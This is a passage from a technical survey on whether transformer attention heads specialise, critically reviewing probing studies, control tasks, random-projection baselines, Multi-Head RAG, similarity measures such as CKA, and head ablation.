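| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
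| Passive auxiliary ("was" → "seen") | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Other auxiliary | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 |
| Adjective | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun compound | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The distance between words does not easily explain the scores for determiners and direct objects. The score for noun compounds is high, but always picking the next word scores just as high.

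The table lists only the best head for each relation, so it doesn't show how well head 8-10 does on other relations. There is some evidence that the head is specialized. In it, words other than nouns mostly attend to a separator token at the end of the text, which Clark and colleagues interpret as the head doing nothing when its function does not apply.

Head 4-10, by contrast, has the best score in four columns. In all four relations, the word usually depends on a word shortly to its right. The head may pick out the main word of the current phrase, which is a consistent function but does not match any single relation in the parser's list.

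The same method found a head for coreference, head 5-4. For a phrase that refers back to something, it picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention was right 27% of the time, choosing the nearest one with the same main word 52%, and a simple set of hand-written rules 69%.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on larger models with 384 heads and added a second baseline, a BERT-large with random weights. In the trained BERT-large, the best head for direct objects scored 86.4%, against 40.5% for the fixed-distance baseline and 12.9% for the best head of the random model. The corresponding figures were 60.7%, 40.4% and 16.8% for subjects, and 84.0%, 78.7% and 11.1% for adjectives, so nearly all of the best head's success on adjectives could come from position. RoBERTa, which has the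 same architecture and more training, scored lower than BERT on most relations, including direct objects (69.3%).

Picking the best of 384 heads is risky for rare relations. For clauses that serve as subjects, fine-tuning BERT on the inference test MNLI raised the best score from 48.1% to 63.0%. But all the scores for this relation are multiples of 1/27, so the rise is probably four more correct answers out of 27.

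In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) looked for heads that specialize in particular linguistic relations. The heads that seemed to link verbs with subjects, or nouns with pronouns, turned out to attend to the next or previous token. Another test examined links between a word and its semantic roles (such as "sell" and the seller), using only sentences in which the linked words were at least two tokens apart. Two of BERT's 144 heads still stood out for attending to these links.

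No single head in either Clark's or Htut's study could parse whole sentences much better than a trivial rule. Clark and colleagues then trained a probe that combines the attention weights of all 144 heads, weighting each head according to the two words involved. It found the correct parent for 77% of words. The same probe reached only 30% when all of BERT's weights except its word vectors were random, and a network given only the words and the distances between them reached 58%. BERT's attention therefore contains a good deal of syntax, spread over many heads.

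These are the best-supported cases of heads that match linguistic categories, but the tests examined only where each head attends, not what it extracts from the verb.

### One column at a time

Researchers still probe individual heads, often to find a place to intervene or a signal to monitor. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) trains a separate linear probe on every attention head of a model that handles video and text, using tasks about what people in a scene believe or want. It then adjusts the heads whose probes respond most strongly. *HalluTracer* (2026) similarly probes heads for truthfulness and uses the best head in each layer to predict, before the model writes an answer, whether it will be true. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) probes 64-dimensional head outputs in a transformer that finds equations to fit data, and compares the heads in a proposed circuit (a set of components thought to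 carry out one operation) with the heads outside it.

Each of these designs can find heads that carry a chosen property. Showing that the heads specialise would also require testing the same heads on other properties, because the best head for truthfulness might also be the best for tense, topic and length. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) tests several linguistic properties in newer models, including a word's base form and its inflection, but it probes whole layers rather than individual heads.

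Searching for the best head also creates a statistical problem, because some heads score above chance by luck. If 144 heads contained nothing about a two-class property, the best of them would score about 51% on 10,000 test items, which is too close to chance to be misleading. On 200 items, it would score about 59%. *HalluTracer* picks heads by their scores on the training data, which favours heads on which the probe overfits. It reduces the problem by repeating the selection on many random resamples of the data and averaging the predictions. The resamples also show how often the same head wins, which helps in judging a claim about one particular head.

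### How much of the score belongs to the probe?

Even if one head scores highest in every comparison, part of its score may come from what the classifier has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving probes a task with no linguistic content. They assigned each word a random part-of-speech tag, so that "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

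A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM language model from 2018, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on randomly assigned ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its extra 0.1 points of accuracy are weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real parts of speech by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

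Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the remedy for high scores that come from the probe itself. Researchers also adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model answers directly, and trains probes to predict which copies will help. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it. The fixed-distance baseline for attention heads has the same purpose.

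Selectivity is less reliable for ranking heads or layers. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second on parts of speech (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). One explanation is that words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which helps a probe with both parts of speech and random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that control tasks assume the vectors do not help with the random tags. But pretrained vectors identify words, and a word's random tag depends only on its identity. The paper's own method, which uses the language model itself as the probe, scored 74.48% on random tags, although other tests suggested that the method adds little knowledge of its own. A head that carries both word identity and part of speech could therefore look less selective than one that carries only part of speech,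 even if both carry part of speech equally well. Reporting both accuracies is safer than reporting only the difference.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the probe has to work. Imagine that two people have the same head outputs, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If their shared probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending it costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for *p* = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for *p* = 0.9. They have to train the probe along the way:

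1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for *K* classes.
2. Both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block.
3. They retrain after every block, with each block roughly doubling the amount of data, until the receiver has all the labels.

If $t_1$ is the number of labels in the first block and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to all the labels in the next one, the total is

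$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_i \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1)$$

If the vectors encode a property in a simple way, it becomes predictable after a few examples, so the total is small. Memorising an arbitrary list takes many more examples.

On the first layer of ELMo, the probe predicted real part-of-speech tags with 97.5% accuracy and random tags with 91.9%, but encoding the real tags took 96,000 bits and the random ones 515,000. Another method, which counts the probe's weights directly, gave 85,000 and 470,000 bits. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still took more bits, 302,000 compared with 173,000.

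Code length was also more stable. With one random seed, the probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.48% vs. 97.31%), but with another seed it was more accurate on the second (97.48% vs. 97.38%). Measured by code length, the first layer was better with all five seeds. Differences between heads are often just as small, so a ranking of heads by accuracy from a single run may change with a different seed.

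Another baseline is an untrained model. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an LSTM with random weights, and a linear probe still got 96.3% on parts of speech. Most words have one usual part of speech, and the output of the random LSTM still carries information about which word went in. Untrained BERT did far worse in the attention tests, because random query and key matrices don't systematically pick out a verb's object. How demanding this baseline is depends on the property being tested. Code length can also show differences that accuracy mostly misses. In a separate set of tests on parts of speech, Voita and Titov found that trained layers reached 97.8% accuracy and untrained layers 95.7%, but the untrained layers needed about 50% more bits.

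### What a random projection would score

None of these controls tests whether a property can be read out of a head better than out of any other projection of the same size, which is the question most specific to heads. A hidden state may encode tense so clearly that it can be read from 64 randomly chosen directions. Jo and Myaeng did not include a random-projection baseline, an untrained model or a control task.

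A simple case shows how high the random baseline can be. Suppose that the hidden states have 768 dimensions, with equal random variation in every direction, and that the average states for past and present tense are 6 standard deviations apart. The best boundary lies halfway between the averages, 3 standard deviations from each, so a probe on the whole hidden state classifies 99.9% of cases correctly.

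Now project the hidden states onto a random 64-dimensional subspace. On average, it keeps 64/768, or 1/12, of the squared distance between the two averages. The distance itself shrinks from 6 to $6/\sqrt{12} = 1.73$, while the random variation along each remaining direction stays the same. The boundary is now 0.87 standard deviations from each average, which gives an accuracy of 81%. In general, for classes *D* standard deviations apart, a random projection from *d* dimensions to *m* gives about

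$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{D}{2}\sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean.

| Distance between classes | Whole hidden state | Random 64 of 768 | Random 128 of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.1% | 61% | 57% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 67% | 60% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 81% | 70% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 93% | 81% |

If the whole hidden state gives 99.9%, a head that scores 80% is unremarkable, because a random projection would score about the same. If the whole state gives only 93.3%, the same 80% is far above the 67% expected from a random projection and suggests that the head favours the property. Scores also vary between random projections. At a distance of 6, about two thirds of them would score between 78% and 83%, and the best of 144 would reach about 85%. BERT-base has 144 heads, so its best head should have to beat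 the best of 144 random projections rather than the average one.

Real hidden states do not vary equally in all directions, so the formula is only a guide and the baseline has to be measured. For an attention head, one could keep the attention weights, replace the value matrix with a random one of the same size, and train the same probe. Repeating this a few hundred times would give a range of scores to compare with the real head's score. Because the attention weights stay the same, any difference would come from the directions that the head reads.

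Some recent controls come close to this. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) replaces BERT's vectors with random numbers of the same size and similar distribution. Random numbers contain nothing about the text, so this is a much weaker test than a random projection of real hidden states, which may contain a lot. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) projects real hidden states onto 64 random dimensions and probes five language models for factors that affect blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally. Probes on the full hidden state generally did better than probes on the random projection, which shows that 64 random dimensions lose some of the information. A control with shuffled labels stayed near chance. A test of heads would instead compare the random projection with a head of the same size.

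The baseline also matters when heads appear redundant. In *Understanding the Hidden State of Language Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of tweets, then sorted the vectors of short tweets into two groups with k-means, which uses no labels. In layer 11, the groups matched the sentiment labels for 79% of tweets. Nine of the layer's twelve heads scored between 77% and 80% on their own, and the other three were close to chance. Xue and colleagues infer that some heads are redundant.

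The paper describes taking the heads from the hidden layer, so they may be slices of the layer's output rather than the outputs of attention heads. Either way, fine-tuning may have pushed positive and negative tweets into two clusters so far apart that almost any part of the vector is enough to distinguish them. The remaining errors would then be tweets that the model puts in the wrong cluster, which would explain why nine heads score almost exactly the same as the whole layer. Random projections might score the same. The three weak heads may also contain information about sentiment, because k-means divides vectors along whatever varies most and could miss a smaller difference that a trained probe could pick up.

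In multi-head latent attention, a newer type of attention used in the DeepSeek models, each layer uses a learned projection to compress the hidden state into one short vector. All the heads build their values and most of each key from this vector. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a small model of this kind and compared probes on the 512-dimensional hidden state with probes on the 128-dimensional compressed vector.

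| Property, layer 12 | Hidden state | Compressed vector |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token refers to a character | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Part of speech | 97.5 | 89.1 |
| Which token it is | 96.5 | 73.4 |
| Position in the text (16 ranges) | 37.2 | 21.7 |

They conclude that the compressed vector keeps content and discards position. This is plausible, because the model supplies position to the keys separately. But 21.7% is more than three times the 6.25% expected from guessing, so the vector still contains some information about position. The perfect match for characters could also be uninformative, because if 95.5% of tokens do not refer to a character, a probe that always answers "no" would get the same score from any vector.

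A random projection from 512 to 128 dimensions would halve the distance between classes, which in the simple case above lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 93.3%. The drop in part-of-speech accuracy from 97.5% to 89.1% might be at least as large as the drop a random projection would cause. The study has no random-projection baseline, so its scores don't show how much of the information was kept because of training and how much any projection to 128 dimensions would have kept.

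## Do heads that lie far apart encode different things?

Probes can only test heads for properties that someone has labelled. It is quicker to compare the vectors that different heads produce for the same text. However, vectors that are far apart don't show that the heads encode different things, because two heads can produce completely different vectors from the same information. Some search systems are already built on the assumption that heads encode different things.

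### Searching with one head at a time

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding documents relevant to a question and adding them to a language model's prompt. Usually an embedding model turns each document and each question into one vector, and the system picks the documents whose vectors are nearest to the question's. In *Multi-Head RAG*, Besta, Kubicek and colleagues (2026) argue that this method works badly when a question needs documents on unrelated subjects. Their example is "What car did Alexander the Great drive?", which needs one document about Alexander and another about car manufacturing. Their vectors may lie far apart, in which case a single question vector cannot be close to both.

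Their method, first released in 2024, searches with attention heads instead. They tested it on SFR and E5, two embedding models with the architecture of Mistral 7B:

1. Run each text through the model and save the outputs of the 32 attention heads in the last layer, at the last token, before the output matrix mixes them. This gives 32 vectors of 128 numbers, which take up as much space as one ordinary embedding of 4,096 numbers.
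2. Score each head once for the whole document collection. The score is $s_i = a_i b_i$, where $a_i$ is the average length of the head's vectors and $b_i$ is the average cosine distance between randomly paired documents.
3. For each question, find the nearest documents on every head separately.
4. Give the nearest document on each head a weight equal to the head's score, the next one half of that, the next a quarter, and so on. Sort the results from all the heads by weight and return the top ones.

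The method needs no extra training because Besta and colleagues assume that the heads of a trained model already cover different aspects of a text. They cite earlier research in support, including the studies of BERT by Clark, Kovaleva and Htut. But those studies found heads that link verbs to their objects or words to their neighbours. Such findings give little reason to expect the kind of division this method needs, such as one head for shipwrecks and another for board games.

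The head scores are also partly arbitrary, because they depend on the length of a head's vectors, which can change without affecting the model's predictions. Doubling a value matrix in SFR and halving the matching output matrices would not change the predictions, but it would double the scores of the four heads that share the value matrix.

The final step favours variety. As published, the algorithm does not add up the weights that a document gets from different heads. If all the head scores are within a factor of two of each other, every head's first choice ranks above every head's second choice. A list of ten documents would then consist of first choices until those ran out, which suits a question about ten subjects. But any 32 sets of vectors that disagree about the nearest document, even at random, would also produce a varied list.

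### Better search results, and one unusual head

Besta and colleagues built three test collections: 4,000 Wikipedia articles in 80 categories (such as countries, shipwrecks and board games), 6,250 legal documents, and 6,250 reports of industrial accidents. For each question, they chose up to 25 categories, drew one document from each, and had a language model write a story that referred to all of them. The search had to find those documents. An "aspect" in these tests is therefore usually the subject of one document, not a property such as tense or sentence structure, though some of the legal categories are styles of writing.

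The main measure in the Multi-Head RAG evaluation gives two thirds of the weight to finding the exact documents and one third to finding any document from the right categories. A search that finds 6 of 10 documents and covers 8 of 10 categories scores (2 × 0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.67. On questions with many aspects, Multi-Head RAG scored 10 to 20% higher than standard RAG on average, with both embedding models. On questions about a single document, both methods put the right one first in at least 24 of 25 cases.

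Each plotted result covers only 25 questions. If success varied by about 15 percentage points between questions, an average over 25 would have a standard error of 3 points. A 10% gain on a score of 50% is only 5 points, so much of the difference in any single comparison could be due to chance. The overall gain is probably real, because it appears with two models and on three collections.

As evidence that heads specialise, Besta and colleagues report that some heads return certain categories more than twice as often as average, such as head 7 for articles about mathematical transforms. But 32 heads and 80 categories make 2,560 combinations. If each head returned ten documents per category on average, and the counts varied only by chance, about four combinations would exceed twice the average. Articles in the same category also tend to have similar vectors, so a search returns them in clumps,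 which makes large chance differences more likely. Chance would not explain the result if the counts were much larger, but searches using 32 arbitrary blocks of numbers might also return some categories unusually often.

### The missing comparison

Besta and colleagues compared Multi-Head RAG with Split RAG, which cuts the finished embedding into 32 arbitrary slices, searches with each slice, and combines the results by voting. Multi-Head RAG did better, and they conclude that its accuracy comes from the heads and not just from having many small vectors. But Split RAG differs from Multi-Head RAG in both the vector it cuts up and the places where it cuts.

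| Search | Vector | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | Finished embedding | None |
| Split RAG | Finished embedding | 32 slices |
| Multi-Head RAG | Attention outputs | 32 heads |
| Not tested | Attention outputs | None |
| Not tested | Attention outputs | 32 blocks after a random rotation |

The attention outputs could simply suit this task better. Each one is a weighted average over the tokens of the text, so it may contain separate information about ten subjects. The feed-forward network that follows might mix that information together.

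One could test whether the boundaries between heads matter by joining the 32 outputs into one vector of 4,096 numbers, multiplying it by a random rotation matrix, and cutting the result into 32 new blocks of 128. The rotation would preserve the information and the distances between whole vectors, but each new block would contain a mixture of all the heads. If searching with these blocks found documents just as well, the gain would not depend on the division into heads. The paper's appendices compare layers and voting rules but do not include this test.

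The appendices contain one hint that real heads differ from arbitrary blocks. Multi-Head RAG did worse on average without the head scores, while Split RAG did about equally well with or without them. The heads may therefore differ more than the slices do in the length or spread of their vectors, and giving some heads more weight seems to help. This doesn't show that the heads encode different subjects. The scores also complicate the rotation test, because rotated blocks would all have similar scores. A fair test would compare heads and rotated blocks both with and without scores.

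Among later search systems, *Think Parallax* (2025) repeats the claim that heads tend to have distinct semantic roles, and splits both the question and the entries of a database of linked facts into separate subspaces for each head. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures which heads of an embedding model attend most to the clue that leads from one document to the next, and uses the eight best heads from one layer.

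### Telling the heads apart

Teimouri and colleagues set out to test whether the heads used by Multi-Head RAG capture different content. They compared SFR's vectors at three stages, but only the first stage gives the outputs of attention heads, while the other two give slices.

They first plotted the 32 vectors of each of 10,000 web documents with t-SNE, a method that arranges long vectors on a flat page so that close neighbours stay close. The attention outputs formed groups, and heads from the same group often overlapped. The slices at the later two stages formed 32 clearly separate clusters.

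Grouped-query attention produces the groups at the first stage, because the four heads that share a value matrix average the same value vectors with different weights. Suppose two tokens have the value vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3). A head with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 outputs (2.4, 1.6), and one with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 outputs (1.8, 2.2). The output of every head in the group lies on the line between the two value vectors, while the output of a head with another value matrix isn't restricted to that line. If all four heads put most of their weight on the same token, their outputs are nearly identical. Besta and colleagues noticed that the attention of all heads in SFR changes sharply at the first line break, which marks the end of the search instruction, so this may happen often in that model.

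The pattern disappears once the output matrix has mixed the heads. The new clusters group slices of the mixed output rather than attention heads, so they don't support Teimouri and colleagues' suggestion that the heads are becoming more independent at this stage.

They then trained a logistic regression to identify the head from a single vector. They used 25,600 vectors for training and 6,400 for testing, which together would cover 1,000 documents. Random guessing would be right 3.1% of the time.

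| Stage | What the vectors are | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outputs of attention heads | 96.4% |
| 2 | Slices after the output matrix | 100.0% |
| 3 | Slices of the finished embedding | 99.9% |

These scores are less informative than they look, because a logistic regression can only exploit differences between the heads' average vectors. Suppose every head had the same average vector and the same number of training examples. With all weights at zero, the gradient for each head's weights is proportional to the difference between that head's average and the overall average, so it is zero. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are then optimal, and the classifier gives every head a probability of 1/32 for any input. Subtracting each head's average from its vectors should therefore reduce accuracy to about 3%.

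A head's average vector is the same for every document, so it contains no information about any particular document. The classifier shows that the differences between the heads' averages are large compared with the variation between documents. Any two blocks of coordinates could pass this test. For example, if the numbers in the first block are usually around 2 and those in the second around −1, a classifier can easily tell them apart.

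### Topics in slices

Teimouri and colleagues also studied topics directly, using GPT-4o to sort 4,000 documents into 25 topics. They then drew heat maps of similarity scores for 960 of these documents, covering eight topics, with one row for each head or slice.

The attention outputs showed no clear relationship with topic. Their rows mostly looked alike in sets of four, as one would expect from shared value matrices. After the output matrix was applied, this grouping disappeared, but there was still no strong link to topic. The most distinctive patterns appeared in the finished embedding. One slice responded only to politics and international conflict, another seemed to follow a feature common to all the documents, and a third was almost the same for every document.

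They conclude that attention heads "operate as distinct functional units", but their own heat maps are evidence against this. The attention outputs, which Multi-Head RAG uses as its vectors, had no visible topic pattern. The patterns that did appear were in slices with no clear connection to any attention head. The heat maps could still miss topics that a head encodes less obviously, since a probe can find information that barely affects similarity scores.

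It's also unclear how unusual the politics slice is. With 32 slices and eight topics, there are 256 combinations in which to spot a pattern by eye. Rotating the embeddings at random and redrawing the heat map would show how often such patterns arise in arbitrary blocks. The topic labels are also uncertain. When Teimouri and colleagues compared whole SFR embeddings with the names of the topics, the nearest topic matched GPT-4o's choice for only 31% of documents, though guessing would be expected to match 4%.

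### Different vectors, same information

A small example shows how heads can be perfectly separable without specialising. Let *s* be +1 for present tense and −1 for past tense, and suppose that two heads output

$$\text{head 1: } (10 + s,\ 0), \qquad \text{head 2: } (0,\ 10 + s)$$

Heads that lie far apart can encode the same thing. Suppose one head outputs (11, 0) for a present-tense sentence and (9, 0) for a past-tense one, while another outputs (0, 11) and (0, 9). Both encode only tense, and either could replace the other if the weights applied to its output were changed. Yet a classifier can always identify the head by checking which coordinate is larger. The two heads' vectors are always perpendicular, so their cosine is 0, and a t-SNE plot would show separate clusters.

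Heads that lie close together can also encode different things. Suppose head 1 outputs (10 + *s*, 0) and head 2 outputs (10 + *u*, 0), where *u* is +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Head 1 then encodes only tense and head 2 only number, but the two vectors always point in the same direction, and no classifier can reliably tell which head a vector came from.

In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) compared two common ways of representing a sentence as a single vector: averaging its token vectors, and using the vector of a special token at the start. In ELECTRA and DeBERTa, two relatives of BERT, these vectors are almost perpendicular, but linear probes on them had very similar average scores across a benchmark of 216 language tasks. In RoBERTa, the two vectors are very close together, but the probes' scores differed greatly on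 some tasks.

They then trained a network to recognise the sequence of phrases in a sentence from one kind of vector and tested it on the other kind. With ELECTRA, the network still worked, so the two kinds of vector seem to encode phrases in the same way despite being almost perpendicular. This could happen if each kind had a large constant part in its own direction and a smaller part that varied from sentence to sentence in the same way for both. The constant parts would determine the cosine, but the network could learn to ignore them. The network did not recognise phrases well from DeBERTa's vectors in the first place, so they don't provide a second case.

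These vectors represent whole sentences rather than heads, but the cosine has the same weakness in both cases. Between heads, it also depends on the arbitrary coordinates each head uses internally.

### Measuring what two heads share

A better approach is to test how well one head's output predicts the other's. After subtracting each head's average vector over the same set of texts, one fits a matrix that predicts the second head's vectors from the first's. $R^2$ is the share of the second head's variation that the prediction explains. It should be computed on texts not used for fitting, since a matrix with thousands of entries can fit a small sample by chance.

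The prediction can be asymmetric. If head 1 encodes both tense and number and head 2 encodes only tense, head 1 predicts head 2 perfectly, but head 2 cannot fully predict head 1. Testing both directions shows which head encodes more information.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how two heads arrange the same texts. For each head, one subtracts the average and computes the dot product of every pair of texts, which gives a table of similarities. CKA measures how well the two tables agree. If *X* and *Y* contain the centred outputs of the two heads, with one row per text, it is

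$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. A value of 1 means that the tables are identical apart from scale. Because CKA compares texts with texts, it never has to match up the coordinates of different heads. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses it to measure how much a language model's hidden states change when someone alters the input.

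The table shows these measures for three pairs of heads. Again, *s* stands for tense and *u* for number, and all four combinations are equally common.

| Head 1 | Head 2 | Linear classifier | Cosine | $R^2$ | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10 + *s*, 0) | (0, 10 + *s*) | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (10 + *s*, 0) | (10 + *u*, 0) | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (10*s*, *u*) | (*s*, 10*u*) | 50% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.02 |

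In the top two rows, $R^2$ and CKA are right, while the classifier and the cosine are wrong. In the bottom row, both heads contain tense and number, so each predicts the other perfectly. But distances depend mostly on tense in head 1 and on number in head 2, so CKA is close to 0.

The low CKA value is the one that matters for a search system. Searching with head 1 would mostly return sentences in the same tense as the question, while searching with head 2 would mostly return sentences with the same grammatical number. Multi-Head RAG could therefore get usefully different results from heads that contain identical information. However, a low CKA between two heads doesn't show that the model treats them differently, because stretching a head's coordinates and adjusting the output matrix to compensate changes CKA without changing the model's behaviour.

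CKA also needs many texts, because with too few it can make unrelated heads appear to overlap. For two unrelated heads of size *m* that vary equally in all directions, CKA is about $m/(n+m)$ with *n* texts. With heads of size 128, this is 0.5 for 128 texts and about 0.01 for 10,000.

*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach and colleagues, 2025) builds similar tables for a 12-layer BERT model, but from the 128 tokens of one text instead of from many texts, and without subtracting the average. The analysis uses the largest entries in each head's table and does not compare the tables of different heads. In the last layer, most heads give similar vectors to tokens that are close together, often in the same sentence, but head 8 gives similar vectors to repeated words anywhere in the text. This pattern held over 20,000 texts, which is reasonable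 evidence that head 8 does something different from most heads in that layer, though repetition is not one of the usual linguistic categories.

They also find that each head's strongest similarities in a given text tend to involve one particular token, which usually differs from head to head. They call this specialisation. But if 12 heads were each assigned one of 128 tokens at random, they would have 11.5 different tokens on average, so the differences are not evidence that training made the heads specialise.

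### Comparing the weights

It is also possible to compare the subspaces that heads read or write without running any text through the model. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, do this with principal angles. The smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other is the first principal angle. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. Their measure adds up the squared cosines:

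$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

For two heads of size *m*, the overlap ranges from 0 when their subspaces are perpendicular to *m* when the subspaces are identical. Rotating or stretching the coordinates inside a head does not change the overlap.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also compare their scores with those of random subspaces, which matters because random subspaces overlap too. Two random subspaces of size *m* in *d* dimensions score $m^2/d$ on average. In GPT-2 small, with heads of size 64 and a width of 768, this is 5.3 out of a possible 64. Only scores well above this baseline suggest training has aligned the heads.

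The measure was used mainly to find heads in different layers that work together, by comparing the subspace one head writes to with the subspace a later head reads from. In GPT-2, it identified known connections between heads more clearly than an older measure based on the size of the weights. It can miss overlap between heads in the same layer because it ignores what the hidden states contain. Suppose the hidden state stores tense in both its first and second entries. A head that reads only the first entry and one that reads only the second have perpendicular subspaces and a score of 0, even though both read tense.

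### How predictable are heads in recent models?

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts each head's queries, keys and values from those of other heads in Llama-3.1 8B, Falcon3-10B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-32B, using about 30,000 tokens of web text per model. For the keys in Llama, a single other head gave a median $R^2$ of 0.57, and the best five together gave an average of 0.76. Before training, the average for a single head was below 0.05.

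The researchers conclude that training makes heads redundant, but part of the effect may come from the hidden states. After training, hidden states may vary mostly along a limited number of directions. Any two projections that pick up those directions would then predict each other well, even if both were random. The comparison with an untrained model can't separate the two effects because it changes both the hidden states and the heads. Random projections of the trained model's hidden states would separate them, as a random-projection baseline does for probes.

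Other results in the paper suggest that the heads themselves become more alike. During OLMo-2's training, the subspaces that a layer's key matrices read overlapped more and more. Those of the query matrices did too, though more slowly, but the value matrices stayed almost perpendicular to each other throughout.

The researchers then saved memory by storing keys and values for only half the heads and reconstructing the rest. In Llama, average accuracy on mathematics tests fell from 36.8% to 34.8% when they reconstructed half the keys, and to 32.5% with half the values. So the heads seem to overlap more in how they select tokens than in what they extract from those tokens. This fits Cordonnier's finding that BERT's heads share query and key directions.

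This is some evidence that heads carry different content. But perpendicular value matrices can still extract the same information, as in the example where tense is stored twice. The loss of accuracy shows only that a linear reconstruction from a few other heads misses something useful. The paper also does not compare the heads' final outputs, which combine the values with the attention weights and which Multi-Head RAG uses for search.

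*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that heads in the middle layers are more distinct from each other than heads in the early and late layers. Besta and colleagues tried the first, middle and last layers for their searches and got the best results from the last. The two studies used different models, so they can only be compared loosely, but their results don't suggest that search works best in the layers where heads differ most.

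All of these measures can miss information that no single head contains, such as the difference between odd and even in the model that Viswanathan and colleagues studied. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) searches for features in the joined outputs of all the heads in a layer, in case a feature is spread over several heads.

### Real heads against random groups

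One study does compare real heads with random groupings of the same coordinates, though in a model that classifies images. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, examined ViT-B, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. For each image, they estimated how much every coordinate of the attention outputs contributed to the model's top prediction, and added up the contributions within each head. This gave 12 numbers per layer. They then asked whether a few heads accounted for most of the total, using the Hoyer sparsity index:

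$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{\sqrt{12} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{12} - 1}$$

Here $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the 12 numbers and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 if all heads contribute equally and 1 if only one head contributes. If six heads contribute equally and the other six contribute nothing, the index is 0.41.

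For the baseline, they shuffled the coordinates of each layer into 12 random groups and recalculated the index. Unlike the comparison between Multi-Head RAG and Split RAG, this changes only the boundaries and keeps the source of the vectors the same. The real heads had slightly higher sparsity than the random groups, but the difference was small compared with the variation between images. They conclude that the heads are "minimally specialized", with the important coordinates spread across many heads.

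The small size of the difference is informative, but comparing the difference with the variation between images doesn't show that it is due to chance. The experiment used 50,000 images, and an average over that many can be very precise even if individual images vary a lot. There may be a real but weak tendency for important coordinates to fall in the same heads.

The index also tests only one kind of specialisation, in which a few heads contribute most of the prediction for each image. If one head responded to colour, another to shape and so on, but all 12 contributed equally to every prediction, each head would have its own role and the sparsity would still be 0. Detecting these roles would require measuring how each head's contribution changes when the colour or shape changes, and doing the same for the random groups. For a language model, the equivalent would be to change the tense or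 topic of a text while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

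## What changes when a head or subspace is removed or replaced?

A probe can read a property from a head even if the model never uses it. Suppose a head outputs (number, tense), and its output matrix multiplies number by 1 and tense by 0. A probe on the head would predict tense with 100% accuracy, but tense never reaches the hidden state. Even if it did, later layers might not use it. A head can also carry a property along with another that the model needs. For example, a head that copies the word "were" to track number also copies its tense.

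Researchers test whether a model uses a head's output, or part of a hidden state, by removing or replacing it while the model is running and measuring how the predictions change.

### Three ways to remove a head

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many texts, and resampled ablation replaces it with the head's output on another text.

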